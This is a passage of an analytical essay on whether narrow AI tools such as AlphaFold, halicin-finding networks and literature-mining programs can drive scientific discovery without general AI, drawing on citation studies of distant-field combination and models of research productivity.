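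Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to arrive without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can wait, because any benefit that requires AGI will still be available once somebody knows how to build it safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument would hold even if tools turned out to be fairly poor at science. He supports his more optimistic claim, that people "may lose surprisingly little", mainly by pointing out that narrow systems already outperform humans at particular tasks, but this doesn't show how much of science consists of such tasks.

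### Where AI helps in the research process

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl try to answer that question in *AI in Science* (2026) by dividing the production of knowledge into four stages. Their example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein.

| Stage | In the drug example | Where AI helps | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Noticing that no known molecule does the job | Finding patterns and anomalies in large datasets | Deciding which ones matter |
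| Idea | Choosing a class of molecules that might work | Suggesting combinations of existing ideas | Narrowing the possibilities and judging what makes sense |
| Design | Proposing particular molecules | Searching among them, which is AI's greatest strength | Weighing effectiveness against safety |
| Testing | Measuring whether a molecule binds | Analysing data and running robots | Interpreting the results |

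AI does best at design because many design problems meet three conditions that Agrawal and colleagues attribute to Demis Hassabis: there are too many combinations to try them all, there is a clear measure of success, and there are enough real or simulated data to train a model. If one in 200 of a model's suggested molecules binds, a team will need about 200 tests on average to find one that does. If one in 50 binds, the team will need about 50 tests, even if the model can do nothing outside chemistry.

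The earlier stages usually need people to interpret what the machine finds. In one study that Agrawal and colleagues describe, Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the fact that a defendant's appearance helps predict whether a judge will jail him before trial. Their algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make release more likely, and human evaluators identified two features that had changed, how well-groomed the person looked and how full his face was. People would probably have missed this pattern without the algorithm, but they were still needed to turn it into a hypothesis.

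The balance also varies between sciences. Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains in fields with plenty of data, such as biology, and smaller ones in theoretical physics, where there may be no training data and progress depends on analogy and new concepts. They cite a finding by Cavalli that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

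In their model, scientific productivity is the product of productivity in the four stages:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α stands for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for testing. The equation strongly favours narrow tools, because making design ten times as productive makes science as a whole ten times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. However, the equation assumes a team large enough to run every test it needs. If each project instead has to pass through the stages one after another, and design takes up a third of the time, even a tool that made design instantaneous would let a team finish only one and a half times as many projects. The same limit would apply to a broadly general model that sped up only design.

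Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that human judgment stays central. They expect this to hold for roughly the next ten years and don't rule out that AI will eventually match people. Their main reason is that much of a scientist's judgment is tacit. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued, people know more than they can tell. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle for programs like BACON, whose programmers had to write down every rule. Agrawal and colleagues concede that it is less of an obstacle for neural networks, which learn from examples.

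Agrawal and colleagues also cite ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. On its second version, the best AI systems' scores rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54 percent by January 2026, compared with 60 percent for the average person. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to persist across the whole range of human judgment. Their figures provide little support for that, although solving grid puzzles is very different from choosing a research question.

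### Narrow tasks and human breadth

Supporters of narrow tools often fail to separate the claim that research tasks are narrow from the claim that people can do any broader work those tasks leave out. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Dividing research into narrow tasks partly answers the argument that research comes without a score, because some narrow results can be measured in a laboratory, such as how strongly a molecule binds. Experiments would have to show how much of hypothesis generation can be divided this way. Narrow tasks also weaken the argument from scarce data in cases where a few simple rules can find a law in a small table. But they don't help when a problem requires knowledge that nobody expected to need. Someone has to divide up the work before knowing which facts will matter, and if they leave out metallurgy, they won't learn from the remaining tasks that the answer was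 there.

The claim that human scientists are enough addresses that problem more directly. Together, they know everything science has published and much that it hasn't, and they can change the plan when a result surprises them. They can also choose the questions and weigh unreliable evidence themselves, which answers the arguments about missing scores and scarce data.

Human breadth doesn't overcome the burden of knowledge as easily, because a team of specialists may not know which other field to consult. Agrawal and colleagues think AI can help here too, by summarising and ranking new papers. Their examples are NotebookLM and Gemini Deep Research, which both run on broadly general language models. Scientists who rely on these tools to learn about other fields are getting part of their breadth from AI. Drexler's services and Aguirre's permitted "oracles" could include such tools, but a rule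 that allowed only single-purpose systems like AlphaFold would exclude them.

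## Whether important discoveries come from combining distant fields

How much scientists would lose without help in reaching other fields depends on how often important work draws on distant fields. Most possible pairs of concepts cross a boundary between fields, as the earlier count showed, but scientists don't pair concepts at random, and most of the good pairs may lie within fields. Evidence on this comes from studies that compare the reference lists of millions of papers with the citations those papers later received, and from studies that observe scientists and designers at work.

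### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million articles to see whether those with unusual reference lists had more impact. One of the four researchers, Benjamin Jones, had described the burden of knowledge a few years earlier. They used pairs of cited journals as a rough sign of the bodies of knowledge a paper combined, and scored them in four steps.

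1. List every pair of works that a paper cites and note which journals they appeared in. A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs.
2. Count how often each pair of journals occurs in all the papers of that year.
3. Shuffle the citations at random, so that every paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links between papers change. Do this several times and count the pairs each time.
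4. Compute z = (observed count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

A positive z means scientists cite the two journals together more often than expected by chance, and a negative z means they do so less often. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper then has a range of scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was overall and the 10th percentile to capture its most unusual pairs. They counted a paper as having an atypical tail if its 10th-percentile score was below zero. By these measures, most science is very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z-score above 99.5, and only 2.67 percent had a median below zero. About 41 percent had an atypical tail.

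A "hit" was a paper in the top 5 percent by citations over its first eight years. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers published between 1990 and 2000.

| Overall conventionality | No atypical tail | Atypical tail |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 5.82 | 9.11 |
| Lower half | 2.05 | 5.33 |

The most successful papers combined a very conventional base with a few odd pairs, and papers of this kind seem to have made up only 6.7 percent of the total. This result supports the value of conventional knowledge at least as much as that of distant combination, though people often cite it for the latter. A few odd pairs add about 3.3 hits per 100 papers whether or not the base is conventional, while a conventional base adds about 3.8 whether or not the paper has odd pairs. Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality.

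Teams added the unusual element more often than individuals did, in half of the papers with three or more authors compared with 36 percent of papers by one author. The teams' papers were no less conventional overall. This gives some support to the view that a group of human specialists can supply its own breadth.

### Outsiders with surprising solutions

The journals a paper cites reveal little about what it proposes. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) therefore measures a paper's content separately from its context. Content is the paper's set of keywords, such as diseases, chemicals and methods, and context is the set of journals it cites. The study covers about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

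Their model predicts which combinations will appear in the following year. It divides each keyword or journal among a number of hidden subject areas and also gives it a popularity. The expected number of papers with a particular combination is

λ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

where θ_id is the share of item i that belongs to area d, and r_i is the item's popularity. Suppose there are two areas and two equally popular keywords. If both keywords belong 90 percent to the same area, the bracket comes to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they belong mainly to opposite areas, it comes to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the model expects the second combination less than a quarter as often. A paper is surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

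Shi and Evans called a paper a hit if it was in the top 10 percent by citations for its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits.

Shi and Evans also asked where the surprising papers came from. Hits were more common among scientists who had published in an unusual mix of fields and among teams whose members had an unusual mix of backgrounds. But what they call expeditions predicted hits better. In these, researchers from one field publish a solution to a problem in a distant field's journals, as when physicists publish in a journal for cell biologists. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and the association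 held even for authors with ordinary careers and ordinary teams.

This is the best statistical evidence that combining distant fields helps scientific discovery. It also suggests that nobody has to master many fields at once, because the outsiders applied what they knew from one field to a problem in another. A broad model might be a good way to match methods to problems in distant fields, but so might a conference for physicists and biologists.

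Shi and Evans admit that they could only study papers that passed peer review. Reviewers probably reject many poor ideas from outsiders, so those ideas are missing from the data, and the outsiders who got through may have been exceptionally good. Shi and Evans therefore call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause advances. They found no significant link between expeditions and hits in patents.

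### Doubts about the scores

Other researchers have questioned whether these scores measure novelty. One objection is that the random shuffle used by Uzzi and colleagues lets any reference replace any other from the same year, whatever its subject. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, tried this on applied physics papers from 1985. The real papers contained one reference to genetics and heredity, and after a single shuffle they contained 1,496. Physical scientists take about 80 percent of their references from the physical sciences, so almost any pair from within a field looks extremely conventional compared with such a shuffle.

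When Bradley and colleagues shuffled references only within a field, the general pattern disappeared. In applied physics, high citations went with atypical pairs but not with a conventional base. The reverse was true in immunology and metabolism research. The study covered only these three fields, and Shi and Evans found a strong effect across biomedicine with a different model, so the benefit may depend on the measure as well as the subject. Bradley and colleagues also report an earlier check by Boyack and Klavans, who pointed out that the winning mix had the highest hit rate in only 64.4 percent of the 243 subject categories in the original study. In Boyack and Klavans' own data, three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4 percent of all atypical pairs, but a reference to such a journal may not involve a second field.

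Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, used 230,854 physics articles to compare Uzzi's score with one that counts a paper as novel if it is the first to cite two particular journals together. The two scores picked out different papers, and both missed some that had led to Nobel Prizes or that experts considered milestones. Uzzi's score also overlapped heavily with measures of interdisciplinarity, which is different from novelty. Fontana and colleagues say that the discovery of giant magnetoresistance, which won the 2007 Nobel Prize in physics, came from work within one field, while the laser spectroscopy work that won in 2005 combined several.

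They also object that novelty depends on how ideas are combined as well as which ideas are combined. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both made of carbon atoms and differ only in how those atoms are arranged. Any method that only checks which journals a paper cites would give a low score to a new arrangement of familiar ideas from one field.

There is some evidence in the scores' favour. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compares them with the judgement of experts at F1000Prime, a service whose members recommend biomedical papers and tag them with labels such as "new finding". An increase of one standard deviation in Uzzi's score went with 7.47 percent more "new finding" tags, a real but small relationship, and the rival score mostly failed the test. The paper also describes interviews with researchers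 who wrote landmark papers in the statistical study of publications. These researchers traced their ideas to practical problems, talks with colleagues and exchanges with other disciplines, and seem to have used references mainly to place the idea in its field.

A reference list can understate how much a paper drew on distant fields as easily as it can overstate it. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton's new calculus helped him find his laws of gravitation, but he presented them in conventional geometry. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite work close to the journal they are publishing in five times more intensively than distant work, probably in part to please reviewers.

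### Analogies in laboratories and design projects

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at leading molecular biology and immunology laboratories instead of using reference lists. *Recording the Lab*, a summary of his work, says that he followed each laboratory for a year and heard 3 to 15 analogies per meeting. He classed an analogy as local if it compared two experiments on the same organism, regional if it compared different organisms, and distant if it went outside biology. Local and regional analogies were common, but distant ones were very rare and played no significant part in the discoveries he observed.

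Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists' analogies, though near, were often based on similarities of structure, meaning that the same relations held between the parts of both things, whereas people in psychology experiments tend to notice superficial resemblances. *Recording the Lab* reports that the scientists also varied their analogies by goal, using short-range ones to repair experiments and longer-range ones to explain mechanisms.

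Dunbar did find that mixed knowledge helped. In a passage quoted in xcorr's *How real science labs work* (2014), he observed that when everyone in a laboratory knows the same things, the group can draw on no more analogies than one person could. He recommended recruiting people with different but overlapping backgrounds, and encouraging local and regional analogies when a problem comes up. A model trained on all of biology would cover nearly all of these backgrounds and analogies.

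However, meetings about current experiments may be the wrong place to look for distant analogies. A biologist trying to work out why a control failed has little use for metallurgy. If a distant analogy transforms a field once in ten thousand meetings, even several years of recordings would probably not include one.

Research on design has found similar results when judges compare finished ideas. A designer who wants to reduce electronic waste could start from existing recycling schemes, a near source, or from edible food packaging, a far one. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, tested which kind works better using OpenIDEO, a website where volunteers propose solutions to social and environmental problems and cite what inspired them. They used text analysis to measure the distance between sources and problems for hundreds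 of concepts in a dozen challenges, and found that the best ideas tended to come from nearer sources.

In his dissertation, *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas*, Chan (2014) concluded that relying too much on distant sources can harm the results. He told the *Pitt Chronicle* ("Where'd You Get That Great Idea?") that reading things totally unrelated to a problem might produce novel ideas, but not necessarily useful ones. Chan and Schunn (2015) called the wider evidence mixed and suggested that distant combinations may increase novelty without increasing creativity, which also requires an idea to be good. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues using engineering patents, very distant patents made it harder for designers to find useful analogies, while very near ones could leave them fixated on existing solutions.

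OpenIDEO's volunteers weren't scientists, and judges who want a workable proposal may underrate a strange one that would have proved useful in twenty years. But the OpenIDEO result agrees with Dunbar's, and neither depends on citation counts.

### Generalists and disruption

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied the whole careers of 3 million scientists through 49 million publications. They used the formula F ∼ N^β to measure how quickly a scientist enters new fields, where F is the number of fields covered by the scientist's first N papers. Herbert Simon, whose career was varied, had a β of 0.72, while Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist physicist, had a β of 0.23. When the number of papers grows tenfold, the number of fields grows about 5.2 times at Simon's rate and 1.7 times at Abbiendi's.

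As a measure of success they used the disruption index, which is high if later researchers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. In its usual form it is

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers fall in the first group and 20 in each of the others, D is 0.4.

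Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, generalists were more likely than specialists to write highly disruptive papers at every career stage. Both groups became less disruptive with age, but late-career generalists did about as well as early-career specialists. Teams of generalists also did better than mixed teams and teams of specialists. Generalists published fewer papers per year, and their share of new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined.

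Combining more fields doesn't explain the generalist teams' advantage. Papers citing more fields were less likely to be disruptive, and generalist teams kept their advantage when Lin and colleagues compared papers that cited the same number of fields. Lin and colleagues propose that generalists benefit from repeatedly becoming newcomers, because each move loosens their attachment to what they learned in training. As evidence, they found that the work a generalist cited most was less likely to date from early in that person's career.

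Part of the decline with breadth may come from how the index works. Papers that cite many fields usually have long reference lists, which give later authors more chances to cite one of those references too, and that lowers D. The comparison between teams is less affected by this problem, but it can't rule out that unusually original people are more likely to change fields. If renewal is the real mechanism, a broad model's knowledge of many fields is a poor substitute for moving between them.

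### Results that other fields reuse

The disruption index also gives high scores to papers that haven't overturned anything. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) used tens of millions of publications to divide citations into three types. In a foundational citation, the later paper also cites work that grew out of the cited paper. In an extensional citation, it mostly cites the earlier work that the cited paper built on. In a generalizing citation, it cites the paper without any of the surrounding literature. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made a foundational citation to an older type of neural network that the transformer was meant to improve on, and a generalizing citation to layer normalization, a technique it used as a ready-made part.

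About 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive were of this last type. Many "disruptive" papers are therefore tools, reviews, datasets or software that people in other fields can use without learning where they came from. A high disruption score for a team of generalists could mean that they overturned a theory or wrote a popular program.

Cross-field reuse has become more common since 1990. The average share of generalizing citations fell from 0.405 in 1950 to 0.214 in 1990, while disciplines were becoming more separate, then rose to 0.382 by 2024. Fang and Evans suggest that the internet and, more recently, language models may have contributed to the rise. Their text analysis also suggests that this borrowing is usually shallow, because authors mention a paper they cite this way only 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.82 times for a paper whose line of work they extend.

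Borrowing a tool from another field is cross-disciplinary synthesis, but it is much less demanding than finding a distant analogy. A biologist who borrows a statistical program has to know that it exists and when it applies, but doesn't have to see a hidden likeness between two subjects. Broad but fairly shallow knowledge, or a good search engine, would be enough for much of this borrowing.

By contrast, papers that founded a new line of research drew on sources hardly more distant from one another than those of ordinary papers, as far as reference lists can be trusted. The difference from the average was only 0.01 standard deviations. Yet the foundation score identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

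### How often distance matters, and for what

Famous examples give a different impression. *The field factor* cites chaos theory, which came out of Edward Lorenz's work on weather prediction, and prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky combined economics and psychology. Such cases show that combining fields can produce major advances, but not how often it does, because people remember the combinations that succeeded. If scientists try 1,000 distant combinations and 20 work, a history of great discoveries will include the 20 and leave out the 980 that failed. Successes that came from combining closely related work are more likely to be left out, because they make less interesting stories.

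Studies that include ordinary papers find disadvantages to working outside one's field. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a rise of one standard deviation in a researcher's specialization was associated with 25.7 percent more citations per paper. Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025) describes a bias in science against researchers who leave their established field. Some of this penalty reflects reputation, so even a good idea from an outsider may be penalized. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* takes the opposite position in its title but cites conflicting evidence, including a study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics.

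These results fit together if combining distant fields is a gamble. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes earlier evidence that papers with novel combinations receive fewer citations on average, but their citation counts vary more, with more failures and more great successes. If the best ideas matter most, as in Charles Jones's growth theory, averages understate the value of these papers. Novel papers also take longer to gain recognition, so a count that stops after a few years misses some of their influence. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* also points out that citations are a poor measure of value for medicine or technology.

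Uzzi's figures allow a rough estimate of how often unusual combinations matter. About 41 percent of papers had an atypical tail, and these papers had 3.3 more hits per 100 than other papers. If the unusual pairs caused that whole difference, they account for about 1.3 of the 5 hits in every 100 papers, or roughly a quarter. The true share could be lower, because good scientists may write better papers and also read more widely. It could also be higher, because journal pairs are a noisy measure. But the estimate would have to be far too low for distant combination to be the usual source of highly cited work.

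Combining distant fields seems to matter most for methods and for ideas that challenge a field. When Shi and Evans compared their scores with expert tags from the successor to F1000Prime, surprising contexts were associated mainly with papers that the experts called technical advances, interesting hypotheses or controversial. One example is a paper by Altschul and others on a program for searching protein and DNA databases. Its combination of cited journals was more surprising than that of 97 percent of papers, but its biological content was quite ordinary. It became one of the 15 most cited articles of all time.

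New findings and new drug targets were mainly associated with surprising content, such as an unexpected pairing of a chemical with a disease. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine also had highly surprising content, but their context was less surprising than the average paper's. Shi and Evans attribute this to prize committees undervaluing work from outside their discipline, but it could also be that people who know one area extremely well make most great medical discoveries. In drug discovery, which supporters of tool AI promise most often, the useful surprises seem to lie largely within the literature that a model specialised in biomedicine would cover.

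## What narrow systems have found without general knowledge

Unexpected pairings of a chemical with a disease seem to be valuable in medicine, and they are among the easiest hypotheses for a computer to produce. A program can find them by counting which terms appear together in papers, without using the terms' meanings. Programs of this kind grew out of Don Swanson's discovery about fish oil, which he published in 1986.

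### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Raynaud's syndrome causes attacks, usually in the cold, that shut off the blood supply to the fingers. By the mid-1980s there were about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, but the two literatures were isolated from each other. Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected them through what researchers now call the A-B-C pattern, in which some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but nobody has linked A to C. *EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) describes his steps.

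1. Searching for papers on Raynaud's (A), he found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. This suggested looking for intermediate concepts (B) in the literature on blood.
3. In articles there whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, he found that dietary fish oil (C) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

Fish oil also made platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less reactive. Its effects were the opposite of what goes wrong in Raynaud's, so it might help patients.

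Three doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the doctors timed how long an attack took to begin. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which isn't caused by another disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. They found no such benefit in secondary Raynaud's. The doctors reported p = 0.05 for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.16, so this part of the evidence is weak.

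Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. But his method may not have led to the trial. The doctors' abstract gives its own physiological reason for trying fish oil and doesn't mention him. Little research followed. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on both fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the last found no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a related blood disorder.

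Accounts differ on how Swanson found the link. Wren credits a program called Arrowsmith, but Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, say that he discovered the associations manually. Cohen and colleagues describe an open search starting from the disease, while Wren says Swanson used the "closed" form of the method, in which a researcher already suspects that A and C are related and looks for the B that connects them. On any of these accounts, Swanson chose the disease, decided that blood viscosity was worth following up, and saw that two opposite effects implied a treatment. A program that counts shared terms can't take the last step, because substances that thicken the blood and substances that thin it share the same terms with Raynaud's.

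### Why the method produces too many candidates

The A-B-C pattern is easy to automate, but the result is an enormous list. Wren processed 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of biomedical papers, and found 10.9 million associations among 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other items, an average of about 193 per item. If none of these associations overlapped, two steps from an average item would reach 193 × 193, or about 37,000 items, a third of the total. The actual number can be higher because a few items connect to nearly everything. The term "blood", for example, appears in 17.5 percent of the records.

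The difficulty is therefore to rank the candidates. One simple way is to count how many intermediate terms A and C share, but this favours vague terms such as "blood" and "females". Wren instead measured how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict:

M(A, B) = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

If A and B each appear in 10 percent of records, chance predicts that both will appear in 1 percent. If both actually appear in 3 percent, M is 3. For an indirect link, Wren took the weaker of the two associations in each chain and averaged over all t intermediate terms:

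score(A, C) = (1/t) × Σ min[M(A, Bₙ), M(Bₙ, C)]

This score did much better than counting at recovering strong, known associations. But it ranked fish oil 1,512th for Raynaud's, while counting ranked it 1,025th. For magnesium and migraine, another of Swanson's discoveries, the rank was 458th with the score and 166th with counting.

Wren's records ran to 2003, so they don't reproduce what Swanson had to work with. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a fairer test, using only records from before 1986. With all 1,852 linking terms, fish oil ranked 141st under one ranking rule and 128th under another. A trained classifier and a filter on the type of concept cut the linking terms to 47, and fish oil rose to 45th at best. An expert could read through 45 candidates, but running a clinical trial of each would be impractical, so someone still has to recognise which one is worth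 testing.

Cohen and colleagues accepted this limit when they built EpiphaNet, a program that displays associations from MEDLINE as a network. They didn't expect it to make meaningful discoveries by itself and designed it for experts to explore.

### Predicting materials from word vectors

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) were looking for thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into electricity. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, they describe a way to rank candidates without listing the intermediate terms.

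The researchers collected 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier judged relevant to inorganic materials. They trained Word2vec, a simple neural network, to predict the words that appear near any given word. Training gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nobody programmed in any chemistry, yet the five materials whose vectors were closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common battery cathode, were all cathode materials for lithium-ion batteries.

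A material's formula and the word "thermoelectric" both have vectors, so the program can compare them directly. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of the short vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (2 + 2) ÷ 5, or 0.8. Tshitoyan and colleagues ranked 7,663 materials that had never appeared in an abstract alongside thermoelectric terms. They compared the ranking with physics simulations of the power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The top ten had an average simulated power factor of 40.8 μW K⁻² cm⁻¹, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the word vectors predicted the order of the power factors better than the simulations did, with a rank correlation of 59 percent compared with 31 percent.

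To test the program on past data, the researchers trained it 18 times on abstracts from before different cutoff years between 2001 and 2018, and took the top 50 predictions each time. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years. The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now one of the best. Two others took eight or nine years to appear, and nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

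Training the program on all of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text, made it substantially worse at analogies in materials science, while removing irrelevant abstracts improved its performance. This counts against the idea that broader training text always helps, but only for a program that represents each word with 200 numbers and so has far less capacity than a large language model.

### Predicting what scientists will do

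The backtest counted a prediction as correct if scientists later studied the material as a thermoelectric. The program could therefore succeed by predicting what scientists would choose to study, as well as by predicting which materials would work as thermoelectrics. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, made the role of scientists' interests explicit by adding data on who had worked on what.

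They built a network in which each paper joins its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. Their program takes random walks through this network, starting from a property such as ferroelectricity (a reversible electric polarisation). It picks a paper that mentions the property, moves to one of that paper's authors or materials, picks another paper with the same author or material, and so on. A walk from one author to another imitates a conversation between colleagues. Experts on a property are likely to think of the materials that often turn up on walks from it. The program then computes vectors from these walks, much as Word2vec does from sentences.

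On the same materials data, these predictions were about twice as precise as those from word vectors, although the program ignored nearly all the text. For new uses of existing drugs, they were 43 percent more precise. The largest gain was for COVID-19. Between 36 and 38 percent of the candidates the program picked from pre-2020 research, depending on the version, had entered a clinical trial by the end of 2020, compared with 10 percent for word vectors. Entering a trial shows that experts took an interest in a drug, but not that it works. The network could also predict who would make discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectrics or ferroelectrics, 40 percent published a discovery of that kind within a year.

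These results suggest that much of discovery in these fields is local search, which agrees with the evidence that scientists mostly combine closely related work. Such predictions are also of limited value, since scientists were already working toward many of these discoveries.

Sourati and Evans therefore turned the program around to look for what they call "alien" hypotheses, which scientists would be unlikely to reach. For each pairing of a material with a property, they measured two things:

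- how plausible it is, judged by the similarity of the word vectors
- how inaccessible it is, judged by how many steps through shared authors separate the material from the property

A setting called β controls the balance. At 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour what experts would think of anyway, and positive values favour what they would miss. At the extremes of −1 and 1, the program ignores plausibility.

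As β rose, scientists were less likely to have published the predicted link by the end of the study, and the links they did publish generally took longer to appear. According to theoretical models, the quality of the predictions held up until β was nearly 0.4. In the cases Sourati and Evans examined, it rose above the average for published discoveries before it fell. The best values of β were usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

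This result bears on the dispute about breadth because a narrow program seems to have found promising links between communities of scientists that don't talk to each other. But the evidence that these links are promising comes from calculations, which covered only about 45 percent of the properties. For diseases, the score measured how close a drug's targets lie to the disease in a network of interacting proteins, which doesn't show that the drug works in patients. Sourati and Evans also point out that their program considers only one kind of relationship, between a material and a useful property.

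In *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery*, Alkan, Sourav and colleagues (2025) describe programs from the 2010s, including one that mapped topics across MEDLINE and one that extracted facts from papers and used them to identify new enzymes that act on the cancer-related protein p53. They think literature-based discovery is still especially valuable in fields where much has been published, but research on generating hypotheses has increasingly turned to large language models. Researchers prompt these models directly, tune them on one science, connect them to databases of known facts, or have several copies propose and criticise ideas. When a language model proposes a link between concepts, it can also write out a mechanism and suggest an experiment, which a ranking of word vectors cannot do.

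### Halicin and the search for antibiotics

Other narrow systems work on molecules instead of text. In 2020 a team at MIT led by James Collins and Regina Barzilay trained a neural network on laboratory measurements of whether each of 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network received each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and learned to predict this single outcome.

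About 5 percent of the training compounds worked. The team then used the network to score about 6,000 existing and experimental drugs and tested the 99 with the highest scores. Of those, 51 worked. The team picked one that other researchers had studied as a possible diabetes treatment and named it halicin. It killed many drug-resistant bacteria and treated infections in mice.

The network scored each molecule. The scientists had chosen the bacterium and the measurement, and they selected halicin from the successful compounds partly because its structure differed from that of known antibiotics. They also had to work out how halicin kills bacteria. It seems to disrupt the flow of protons across the bacterial membrane.

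By 2025 the MIT group had moved from ranking existing molecules to designing new ones. Its generative models produced more than 36 million possible compounds. The researchers made 24 of them, and seven showed selective antibacterial activity. Two leading compounds reduced gonorrhoea and MRSA infections in mice, but both are still far from being approved drugs.

A narrow system can propose a mechanism when people can reduce the question to which protein a molecule binds. That same year, Jonathan Stokes, who was first author on the halicin study, and his colleagues at McMaster University found an antibiotic candidate called enterololin. They used DiffDock, a program that predicts how a small molecule fits a protein, to find out how it might work. DiffDock predicted that enterololin binds to a group of proteins that bacteria use to transport fats attached to proteins, and laboratory experiments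 supported this.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold's question also came from people, and biologists already knew why the answer would be useful. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies how to support innovation, has examined what happened after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021. Richardson (2026) summarises the findings in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*

Five years on, AlphaFold 2's reach, measured by direct and indirect citations, is still growing at an increasing rate, while growth has tapered off for other high-impact biology of the period. Papers that build on AlphaFold 2 are also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Researchers using it were significantly more likely to publish and validate new protein structures, and their structures were more often unlike those already known. Richardson suggests that the tool made studying unfamiliar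 proteins less risky. Determining a structure by experiment is slow and expensive, so scientists had tended to pick proteins they were fairly sure would work.

AlphaFold 2's effect on practical applications was "moderate and mixed". The lab looked at patents, clinical articles and disease-related research. Work linked to AlphaFold 2 showed benefits, but other leading developments in structural biology often had a similar impact. Richardson offers two explanations: five years may be too short, or the tool may cover too little of the work involved in developing a drug. If the second is right, developing a cure takes much more than solving one hard scientific problem. A broadly general model might help with more of that work, but Richardson also suggests cheaper options, such as tools that handle several related tasks and software that fits them into laboratory routines.

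These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of AlphaFold 2 from the effect of who chose to use it. Ambitious laboratories may have adopted it sooner, and they would probably have published more unusual structures anyway.

### Crowding where the data are

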